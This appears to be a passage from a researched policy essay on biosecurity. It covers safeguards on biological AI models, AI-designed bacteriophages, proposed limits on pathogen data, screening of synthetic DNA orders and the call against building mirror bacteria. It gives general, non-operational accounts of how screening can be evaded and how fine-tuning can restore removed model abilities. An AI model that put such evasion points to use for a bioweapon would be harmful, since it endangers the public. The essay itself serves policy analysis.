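They pointed out that society does not rely on promises alone to protect people in medical trials or to make sure laboratories handle Ebola virus safely. They also doubted that developers could assess their own models well. Academics are under pressure to publish quickly, most of them know little about biosecurity, and no standard method of assessment existed. These are good reasons to expect failures even from people who mean to keep their word, which makes this objection harder to answer than a complaint about bad faith.

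Bloomfield and colleagues wanted governments to require an independent evaluation of some biological models before release, whoever had paid for the work. An agency could then order restrictions, such as access only through an API, though it would start from a presumption of openness. Since it could be dangerous to test whether a model can design a pandemic virus, evaluators would use harmless stand-ins. The rules would cover two kinds of model:

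- models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large amounts of computing, for example more than $10^{26}$ operations
- models trained with less computing on especially sensitive data that is not widely available

The first category may have been nearly empty. The largest training run that a later survey found for a specialised biological model used about $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of the number in that example. If so, almost everything would depend on the second category, and on somebody deciding which data counts as sensitive.

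The study also covered 59 publications that described biological models. Of these, 58% had an author in the United States, 19% in Britain and 14% each in China and Germany. Among the 20 models trained with the most computing, all but two had an American author, so American legislation could have reached a large part of the field. Americans made up 56% of the pledge's signatories, close to their share of the publications, but researchers in China made up only 3%, compared with 14% of the publications. The two measures are not exactly comparable, because one publication can have authors in several countries, but that does not explain such a wide gap for China.

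### What developers did after the pledge

The best evidence on current practice is a 2026 database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. It covers 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024. Epoch's staff searched about 34,000 papers, used language models to pick out the relevant ones and extract the details, and checked 72 notable models by hand. They also checked every safeguard the language models had found. Safeguards include restricting who can use a model, blocking harmful answers and removing dangerous material from the training data.

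| What Epoch AI recorded | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard, all models | 3.2% |
| Any documented safeguard, frontier language models | 95% |
| Any documented safeguard, all other models | 1.4% |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Tests for risky abilities before release | 2.3% |
| Open code for running the model | 58% |
| Shared training data | 46% |
| Open weights | 23% |
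| Available only through an API | 3.8% |

The frontier language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, account for more than half of all the models with safeguards. Based on the percentages, only about 17 other models had any documented safeguard, and roughly six of those had filtered their training data.

The United States and China together produced most of the models for which Epoch could identify a country. Epoch could do so for only about 72% of the database, and it had little information about the models drug and biotechnology companies build for their own use. Universities produced the large majority of the models, although companies were more prominent among the 72 notable ones.

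These models also take little computing power to train compared with frontier AI. Among those whose training compute Epoch could estimate, the smallest would have taken about a day to train on a single graphics processor. Epoch concluded that progress depends more on the quantity and quality of data than on computing power. Hundreds of groups can therefore do this work, many more than could do the bird flu experiments in 2012, and a pledge that most of them don't sign can't restrain the field for long.

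A few developers nevertheless influence many others. About one in five models in the database is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, and 58 of these build on a single family, ESM-2. If the makers of a widely used model add a safeguard before release, many later models may inherit it.

### Why the figures do not measure the pledge directly

It would be unfair to read the 1.4% as the share of developers who kept their promise, because the signatories promised only to deal with meaningful risks. Nearly half of the models are for protein engineering or for designing small molecules, mostly for drugs, and many of these pose little risk. A model that helps chemists find a more stable enzyme may not need any safeguard. Fewer models deal with dangerous microbes. For example, 38 of the models with known training data used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences.

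Many of the developers also never signed the pledge, which was for people who work on protein design. The database covers nine categories, including gene editing, vaccine design and AI agents that carry out research. Epoch's published analysis does not separate signatories from non-signatories.

The figures also cover only what developers wrote down, and a paper that doesn't mention risks doesn't prove that nobody considered them. A laboratory might have asked a biosecurity expert for advice and left the conversation out of its paper. Signatories have less excuse for such an omission, since the ninth commitment was to communicate risks as well as benefits.

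Every model in the database came out after the pledge, so the figures cannot show whether practice improved. A proper test would compare signatories' models with similar ones from other laboratories, before and after March 2024. The database does rule out a large effect on the field as a whole, because documented safeguards were still very rare outside frontier language models two years after the leading protein designers made the pledge.

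### The virus data left out of Evo 2 and ESM3

Two of the exceptions come from teams that included signatories. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained the model Evo 2 on about nine trillion letters of DNA from every major branch of life. Two of its developers, Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, signed the pledge. ESM3 is a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, and two of its developers, Alexander Rives and Neil Thomas, also signed.

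The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria. The developers of ESM3 removed certain data on viruses and other disease-causing organisms from the training data for the version whose weights they released. Both teams wanted to publish a useful model that would be bad at designing the most dangerous things.

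The omissions made the models less capable with viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing viral proteins made ESM3 noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses, and that Evo 2 was poor at predicting how well altered human viruses would function. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) concludes more generally that the make-up of the training data shapes what a model can do. This protection also left researchers who study human viruses to make vaccines with a worse tool.

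Epoch AI warns that if a model's weights are public, fine-tuning can restore an ability that developers removed by leaving out training data. Leaving out data is therefore most useful against people who would use a downloaded model without modifying it. It protects much less against capable groups that want the missing ability, and they are the non-signatories that matter most.

It is also hard to say how much credit the pledge deserves. None of the ten commitments specifies which data to leave out. The Evo team had already made the same choice for its first model, released in early 2024, at about the time of the pledge. Hie told The New York Times (2026), "We just wanted to be extra careful." Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called the precaution commendable, particularly because the developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere". Hie and his colleagues would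 probably have been careful whether or not they signed anything. The pledge may have had more influence on developers who had never considered the question, but if so, few of them recorded it.

### Viruses designed with AI

In September 2025, a team that included Hie posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* as a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by a journal. The team had used Evo to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists had been making copies of natural virus genomes for years, but nobody had used AI to write a whole working genome before.

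The journal version of *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) came out in *Science* on 6 August 2026. The team based its designs on a natural bacteriophage that biologists have studied for almost a century, which infects the common gut bacterium *E. coli* and is harmless to people. Evo generated about 700,000 versions of its genome, according to The New York Times, and the team chose 285 to make and test in the laboratory. Sixteen of them, or 5.6%, produced working viruses. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus, and a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to it, which a mixture of similar natural viruses could not do. This is promising for medicine because doctors hope to use bacteriophages against infections that no longer respond to antibiotics.

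The publication renewed concern, and by September writers were discussing the "new viruses" as a fresh warning. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* points out that the result was almost a year old by then. Journal editors could not have withheld it as they withheld fission papers in 1940, because the researchers had put it online eleven months before *Science* printed it.

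Independent scientists disagreed about how worrying the result was. Patrick Cai, who works on synthetic genomes at the University of Manchester, thought it opened the way to much larger designs. Others stressed its limits in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, thought the danger was lower than with ordinary language models, because the researchers had to test their designs one at a time and most failed. Simon Jackson, who studies bacteriophages in New Zealand, noted that half of the working viruses had picked up mutations, so natural evolution had probably helped correct the model's mistakes. The protein chemist Oliver Crook told The New York Times that the new viruses were not radically different from natural ones.

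Misuse is also harder because AI-assisted biology still requires a great deal of laboratory work, as Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reported. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, also thought that AI models could not yet design viruses that infect people. She pointed out that making the bacteriophages had required elite scientists, advanced equipment and plenty of money. But she warned that if a model could reliably produce working designs, anyone with a laboratory would need much less time and effort to get one.

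The experiment gives some support to both sides of the argument about pledges. The team chose a harmless virus and used a model that lacked the most dangerous data, in keeping with the pledge. But these precautions were voluntary, and another team could have skipped them. The American policy of July 2026 would not usually have stopped the design stage either, because it does not cover most purely computational research. Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, the non-profit organisation that commissioned Epoch's database, told Scientific American that the field was "running on a lot of goodwill".

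### The proposal to restrict new pathogen data

If data limits these models more than computing does, controlling access to data might be a way to control them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues) proposed this in *Science* in February 2026. The article had twelve authors, though Newsmax and some other outlets credited it to more than 100 researchers. The larger group had endorsed one of the 2025 Asilomar entreaties, which opposed harmful uses of biological AI.

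The twelve authors wanted governments to limit public access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data". They compared this with medical privacy, where scientists already accept that they can't download identifiable patient records from an open website, and research on those records continues under supervision. Jassi Pannu, one of the twelve, complained in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no experts had published guidance on which biological data is risky, so developers such as the Evo team had been guessing.

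The companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues divides biological data into five levels. Nearly all of it belongs to level 0 and would stay completely open. Level 1 is general information about the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Level 2 data would help a model learn how viruses infect animals or cross from one species to another. Level 3 concerns what makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment. Level 4 covers altered viruses that are more dangerous in these respects than their known natural relatives.

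The controls would become stricter at each level. Data providers might ask users to identify themselves, limit downloads, or log who has used what. For the most sensitive data, the authors recommend a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved scientists run their own programs on the data and can take away only results that somebody has checked. OpenSAFELY gives researchers in England access to health records this way. Models trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside the system.

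This proposal would restrict data at the source, so it would affect every developer, including those who had never heard of the 2024 pledge. By contrast, when the Evo team left virus genomes out of its model's training data, those genomes remained on public websites for anyone else to use. The restriction might also make open release safer, because a downloaded model would be less dangerous if its new owner could not get the data it lacked. But it would apply only to new data, so the benefit would grow slowly as laboratories produced better measurements.

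### Objections to data controls

The proposal assumes that a model needs detailed laboratory measurements before it can predict how a change in a virus's genes affects its spread or severity. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues admit that this may be wrong. Some models already make useful predictions about viruses from genetic sequences alone, and they cite the bacteriophage work as an example. If larger models can learn enough from ordinary sequences, governments would have to either restrict far more data or accept that the controls do little. Allison Berke told Scientific American that researchers do not yet know how training data translates into ability. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological risks, also considers it an open question how broad the controls would have to be.

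*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher, raised a more practical worry. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and within weeks others were measuring how it attached to human cells. Vaccine makers used such findings before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal might have placed many of those measurements at level 3 or 4. It would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how serious this one would be, and a committee might have taken weeks to decide.

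This objection is serious, but governments could address much of it by keeping data on a newly discovered human disease open unless a panel decided to restrict it. A slow panel would then delay the restriction rather than the vaccine. Some dangerous data could become public permanently, but that seems better than delaying a vaccine while people are dying of the disease.

Other scientists doubt that the danger justifies any controls. Many of the virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* in 2025 were sceptical about both the benefits and the near-term risks of biological AI tools in their field. Their scepticism deserves weight because they know how hard the laboratory work is. But they were unsure how their views would change as the tools improved, and few people in early 2025 would have predicted that a model could write a working virus genome that year.

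Controls could also damage careers and widen inequalities. Universities have come to reward researchers who share their data, code and models, and may give less credit for a dataset that few people can open. Scientists at poorer institutions may find it harder to win approval or use a secure system. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues ask governments not to shut out less wealthy institutions and countries, although governments will need money to prevent this.

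The hardest problem is restraining those outside the agreement. A government or company may hold private data that foreign rules cannot reach, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model trained on such data can do. A laboratory in a country without controls could also make its own measurements and post them online. Guerra argues that access controls will not work if they cover only half the world, and she singles out China as a necessary partner. She is right about data that somebody has already posted, since one public copy lets people get around the controls.

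Her standard may be too strict for measurements that nobody has made yet. The most sensitive ones require work with dangerous viruses in high-containment laboratories, which are expensive and need government permits, so far fewer groups can produce such data than can train a model on it. If the United States, Europe and China each restricted what their own laboratories publish, the restrictions would cover most of the groups that can produce the data. Even if China did not take part, the data would probably reach the public more slowly.

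## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

In their 2024 pledge, protein designers promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. DNA synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA, and the customers who place them, before shipping. It can stop people who reject the pledge or have never heard of it, because they still need the DNA.

A virus genome on a computer, like a designed protein, can do no harm until somebody makes it, and even then it has to work in a living cell. Wormuth, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes buying DNA as the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". Anyone who wanted a dangerous virus had to find a sample of it until 2002, when microbiologists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The price of synthetic DNA has since fallen by a factor of more than 300.

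*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, ranks DNA above more than 200 other points at which someone might block a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires synthetic DNA, and a DNA order shows who the customer is and what they want, whereas an order for pipettes reveals very little. Long, accurate pieces of DNA are also hard to make, so relatively few companies sell them.

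About 200 companies supply synthetic DNA, of which a third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. That is far from the handful of closely monitored suppliers Bostrom had in mind, and it makes controlling the DNA supply a rather unreliable way to block dangerous research.

### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier's software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match doesn't prove bad intent, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests order such sequences too. Gammack writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that staff at companies like the one he runs then look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

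To check a customer, a supplier may read their publications, confirm that they work where they claim to, and consult sanctions lists. If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order and report it to the authorities. Suppliers may also keep records of what they sold and to whom, so that investigators can later trace a dangerous sequence that nobody noticed at the time.

### The International Gene Synthesis Consortium

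In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. The episode drew attention to how little suppliers were checking, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Three years later five companies (Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies) founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They agreed on a common protocol for checking the complete sequence of every gene order and the customer who placed it.

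The Consortium is still voluntary. It became a non-profit corporation in California in 2015, with voting membership for gene synthesis companies and associate membership for smaller firms, non-profit organisations and universities, according to BioSpace's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives*. By 2022 it had 23 members from the United States, Europe, Britain, China and elsewhere, so this is one pledge that Chinese companies have joined. A company must show that it can screen orders before it joins, but EBRC notes that nobody has to test it again. Gammack, whose industry set up the arrangement, calls it "largely an honor system".

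Writers usually credit Consortium members with about 80% of the world market. The figure goes back to the founding announcement, Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009), which puts the five founders' share of global gene synthesis capacity at approximately 80%, "according to the companies". In a later statement carried by SynBioBeta, the Consortium said it "has grown to represent approximately 80%" of capacity. Both can be true only if the rest of the industry grew about as fast as the membership, and it is more likely that people kept repeating a round number.

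The figure's meaning has also changed as people have repeated it. Yassif gives it as a share of the market and infers that about one in five orders goes unscreened. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, attributes the estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened to experts. But a share of capacity is not the same as a share of orders, and some companies outside the Consortium screen too. Nobody has published a count that would show what share of orders goes unscreened.

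### Why 80% of the market is not an 80% chance of being stopped

Honest customers choose a supplier on price and delivery time, but a customer who expects to be refused has every reason to look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. If that supplier is easy to find, the customer can avoid screening no matter how much of the market the other suppliers have.

Suppose instead that the buyer cannot tell who screens and picks suppliers at random. Let s be the chance that a given supplier screens, and assume that those who screen never miss a dangerous order. Let r be the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, either because the supplier reports it and the police act, or because the buyer is frightened off. Otherwise the buyer tries again. The chance P that the buyer eventually gets the DNA is then

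$$P = (1-s) + s(1-r)P, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{1-s}{1-s+sr}.$$

| Chance that a supplier screens | No refusal ends the attempt | 10% of refusals end it | Half of refusals end it | Every refusal ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 98% | 89% | 80% |
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 100% | 71% | 33% | 20% |
| 90% | 100% | 53% | 18% | 10% |

The 20% that people infer from the Consortium's market share appears only in the last column, where a single refusal stops the buyer permanently. If refusals have no consequences, a buyer who keeps trying always succeeds. Reporting and record-keeping therefore matter about as much as the number of companies that screen.

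Even the 80% row is generous for a buyer working through a list of suppliers, because that buyer's chances depend on how many companies screen. Members account for 23 of roughly 200 companies, or little more than a tenth. Some non-members also screen, so the true share is higher, but it is unknown how much higher.

IFP reached a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, which also accounts for people deterred from ordering at all. In the model, raising the share of companies that screen orders from 10% to 20% achieved almost nothing, while the benefit rose quickly above 50 or 60%. IFP therefore wants more than 80% of *companies* to screen by 2030, a target much harder to reach than the Consortium's 80% of capacity.

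The same paper argues that it should be hard to find out which suppliers don't screen. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities where LoJack was introduced because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, even though fewer than 2% did. The comparison is good but limited. Unlike car owners with LoJack, suppliers that screen have a commercial reason to advertise it, and careful buyers need to know which suppliers to trust.

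### What tests of suppliers have found

Researchers have tested suppliers by placing orders that should raise questions. A 2025 study suggested that many companies shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. According to IFP, people argued fiercely over the study's method, but several unpublished studies, which industry and governments helped design, supported the general finding that current screening would not stop a determined buyer. Outsiders have to take the unpublished studies partly on trust, because publishing them in full would show dangerous buyers how to evade screening.

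Some companies don't screen orders, and some that do miss dangerous sequences. The second problem may be growing, because most screening software looks for resemblance to known sequences, and AI models can design sequences that resemble nothing in the databases. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review of trends for NTI, recommends exploring software that judges what a sequence might do instead of what it looks like. IFP thinks this problem is the less urgent one for now, because nobody needs AI to get an order past a company that doesn't screen.

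Suppliers have responded by improving their tools and by asking for regulation, which is unusual for an industry. They want regulation because a company that screens pays staff, delays some orders and turns away some customers, so a rival that doesn't screen can charge less. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) made the same point about companies in the United States and abroad. This pledge puts its signatories at a disadvantage for as long as they keep it, whereas the biologists of 1974 gave up a few experiments for a few months.

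### Benchtop synthesisers

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so the laboratory no longer has to order it from a company whose staff might ask questions. Bostrom's proposal for a chokepoint depended on nobody being able to buy such a machine, but they are already on sale.

DNA synthesis machines don't yet replace the commercial suppliers. IFP notes that making good-quality gene-length DNA still takes sophisticated chemistry and quality control, which few buyers could reproduce. If the machines improve, the control point moves from the companies that sell DNA to the companies that sell the machines. American health department guidance, as ASPR summarises it, already recommends that manufacturers verify their customers and have the machines identify sequences of concern before making them.

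Screening is easier to build into a new DNA synthesis machine than to add to one somebody already owns. A DNA supplier can also update its screening overnight for every customer, while a machine in a private laboratory may be out of its maker's reach, much like a downloaded AI model. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (November 2026), Monrad and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on securing these machines. They would probably know, because they work for Sentinel Bio, which funds much of this kind of research.

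### The American rules for federally funded buyers

The United States used research grants to move screening from advice towards obligation. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the history since 2002 as a series of reactive steps by government and private organisations. The government first published voluntary guidance for suppliers. In April 2024, the White House science office issued a framework under which anyone using federal life-science money would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that screened.

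Parts of the framework took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, in the same executive order that tightened the rules on gain-of-function research. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and will apply in full from October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out how it differs from the 2024 framework:

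| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a supplier screens | Mostly the supplier's own word | Certification, with screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Testing | No common system | NIST tests both software and suppliers |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers asked to report them | Screening services also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
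| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | New machines must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |

Certified suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding at once and for up to five years afterwards, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, 王 (2026) writes that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the policy covers only newly sold machines. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines.

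The larger gap is that private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. A supplier that serves both federal grant holders and private customers may find it simpler to screen everybody, and Esvelt hopes that many will. A supplier with only private customers has no such reason to screen. The check is meant to stop malicious strangers, but they are unlikely to hold federal grants, so the rule is unlikely to cover them. The certification scheme is also hard to reconcile with IFP's advice about secrecy, because grant holders can't follow the rule unless they know which suppliers have qualified.

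### The June 2026 letter and the bills in Congress

On 3 June 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies joined scientists and former officials in signing a letter that asked Congress to make screening compulsory. IFP and another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter. The signatories included Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman. David Baker, who had already signed the protein design pledge, also signed. There were 69 signatories, according to NSCEB (2026), the newsletter of a congressional commission on biotechnology. They included executives of gene synthesis companies, according to Quartz (2026).

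*Open Letter* (2026), printed in full by GEN, calls for a legal duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them, and to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat even when no single order looked suspicious. The signatories mention that AI systems now outperform expert virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but concede that the evidence on present-day danger is "genuinely mixed". They think the case for screening doesn't depend on one's views about AI.

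The signatories asked the state to regulate a different industry and made no pledge about their own work. Signing required very little of the AI companies, so it is weak evidence of restraint on their part. That hardly counts against the proposal, since the leading DNA suppliers were asking for the same law.

US Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the bill would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and would include audits and tests in which people try to get past the checks. Civil penalties could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations,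 according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*.

The letter asked Congress to act "this session". By mid-November, neither the Senate bill nor a bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law. NTI was by then urging the sponsors to combine the two bills and aim for the next Congress, which begins in January 2027 and where they would have to reintroduce the text. California has considered its own screening bill, Assembly Bill 1864, though Gammack worries that separate state laws would be awkward to administer and easy to avoid.

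### Europe, New Zealand and China

Other governments are at a similar stage. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would mostly loosen regulation, but it would require screening as a security measure. Britain named mandatory screening as a priority in its biological security strategy in 2025, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. IFP says leading Chinese suppliers have taken significant steps on biosecurity, but it names no Chinese law or bill requiring screening.

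China matters most because it has more suppliers than any other country. Even if every company elsewhere screened, they would make up only about two-thirds of the world's suppliers, so meeting IFP's target of 80% requires many Chinese companies to screen too.

American purchasing rules may have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. IFP spoke to a German company that had bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. The same pressure could work on Chinese exporters, but not on a company that sells only at home.

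Some Chinese and American experts also support mandatory screening. In an undated joint statement, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and NTI call on the international community to "pursue mandatory nucleic acid synthesis and customer screening requirements", in keeping with each country's laws. Dai Huaicheng, the association's secretary-general, and Jaime Yassif signed it after a series of "Track II" talks, in which experts meet without formally representing their governments.

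The statement commits neither government to anything, but it is promising because it aims only to keep modern biology out of the hands of *non-state* actors. Neither country would have to limit its own research or trust the other's account of its military laboratories, and each would benefit if suppliers in the other refused DNA to a criminal or terrorist group. Screening would do nothing to stop a state programme like Biopreparat, because a state can make its own DNA or order a supplier to cooperate.

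### Costs and remaining limits

Checking sequences is cheap, and free software exists for it, but checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. It also cites British estimates that society would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, or £150 million a year after costs. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of a man-made pandemic, which cannot be based on past cases because nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. The lack of known cases also helps to explain why some suppliers see little point in screening.

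Some of the work falls on people other than the suppliers. Esvelt expects the new American policy to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers. NIST has little time to write standards and test suppliers, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", which Endy doubts will be enough. Hopkins also lists regulatory capture among the risks, since established companies might shape the rules to suit themselves. ARI replies that uniform standards would prevent this, which is plausible if the standards are cheap to meet but less so if every small supplier has to pay for an audit.

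Screening may also become less effective. Monrad and colleagues report that advances in laboratory technique and AI agents have forced them to change their strategy within the past six months. They are optimistic about better software and stricter rules, but say they would put their money elsewhere if screening proved less robust than they hoped.

Gronvall's more basic objection is that screening orders does nothing about the many ways to alter an organism's DNA without ordering a new sequence. She supports screening as one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. IFP doesn't really disagree, since it presents screening as a stopgap while those defences are built, which it expects to take years even with help from AI.

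## The call not to build mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world not to build a bacterium made entirely of mirror-image molecules, which nobody could yet build. DNA suppliers, by contrast, screen orders because people can already build dangerous viruses. Most previous warnings also came at a later stage of the research. Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their bird flu experiments before the 2012 pause, and the United States had already used two nuclear weapons by the time diplomats tried to limit them. Many countries were then unwilling to give up the option of nuclear weapons by law, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes in comparing the nuclear threat with that of mirror bacteria.

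### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Chemists call this property chirality. Both forms have the same atoms connected in the same way, but if one form fits an enzyme, the other usually doesn't. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones.

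Chemists have made mirror-image molecules for decades. The body's enzymes can hardly break them down and the immune system largely ignores them, so they can last longer as drugs. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article from the National University of Singapore, counts more than 20 approved medicines with at least one right-handed amino acid. One, etelcalcetide, consists almost entirely of such amino acids and treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients.

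Unlike these molecules, a mirror bacterium could reproduce. All of its DNA, proteins and other chiral molecules would be reversed, and with suitable food it would grow and divide like an ordinary bacterium. Evolution cannot produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. Nobody has reported making one, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

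### Why the authors feared it

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues described the danger of mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024) and published a 299-page technical report with it. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. Immune cells cut up an invader's proteins so they can display the pieces, but in experiments mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably provoke antibodies.

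Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. Mirror bacteria might keep multiplying instead. They would not need to be specially adapted to a particular host, so a single strain might infect people, animals and plants.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble finding food, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them, but the authors judged that there were enough nutrients with no handedness to sustain them. Drug makers could probably develop mirror antibiotics for patients, but it would not be possible to treat every forest and field. The authors wrote that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and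 animal species.

They also rejected the solution that had reassured biologists at Asilomar, using weakened strains that die outside the laboratory. Evolution or human error might undo the weakness, and once one group had shown that a mirror bacterium was possible, another could make one without the weakness.

### The authors and their own research

The 38 authors worked in Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, an earlier manuscript of the article by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, lists three of them in China, at institutes in Shenzhen and Shanghai and at Tianjin University. A fourth, based in Michigan, also had a Chinese post. Tianjin University publicised its professor's part in the warning. The group also included George Church, Drew Endy, Kevin Esvelt and two Nobel laureates.

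Some of the authors had hoped to build mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, the article's first author, told The New York Times (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool" because a mirror cell would start a second tree of life. Governments had also funded research toward mirror life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Chinese and European funders supported related work.

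Scientists had warned about mirror organisms in *Science* as early as 1992, but nobody had studied the risk thoroughly. According to Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, began paying Esvelt in 2019 to study biological risks, including this one. Most of the 38 authors were sceptical at first and changed their minds during the analysis. That makes their warning more credible than one from people with nothing to give up, although a group formed to study a danger may have attracted people inclined to see one.

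The authors thought the capability was "likely at least a decade away". Hunt (2024) writes in *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’ risks of research into mirror life* that reaching it within ten years would take a coordinated effort similar in scale and budget to the Human Genome Project. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates that it would take 10 to 30 years and cost about half a billion dollars. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, and in it one of the authors, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, explains that nobody knows how many of the steps will be hard.

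Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted funders to refuse such projects and governments to consider new laws. Nobody has the job of deciding when the evidence is compelling, which is the same flaw as in the 2015 statement on germline editing. The text is also a recommendation, so signatories made no formal promise that a colleague could accuse them of breaking. Researchers who gave up their own plans made the clearest commitment.

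### Meetings, funders and governments

The authors set up a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to pay for meetings and research on the risk. In February 2025, participants at the anniversary meeting at Asilomar endorsed a call not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. That June, nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists, officials and funders met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, where participants agreed that mirror life posed significant risks. Further meetings followed in Manchester and Washington.

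Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. In October 2025, UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, but did not rule any of it out. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, an expert advisory body, recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

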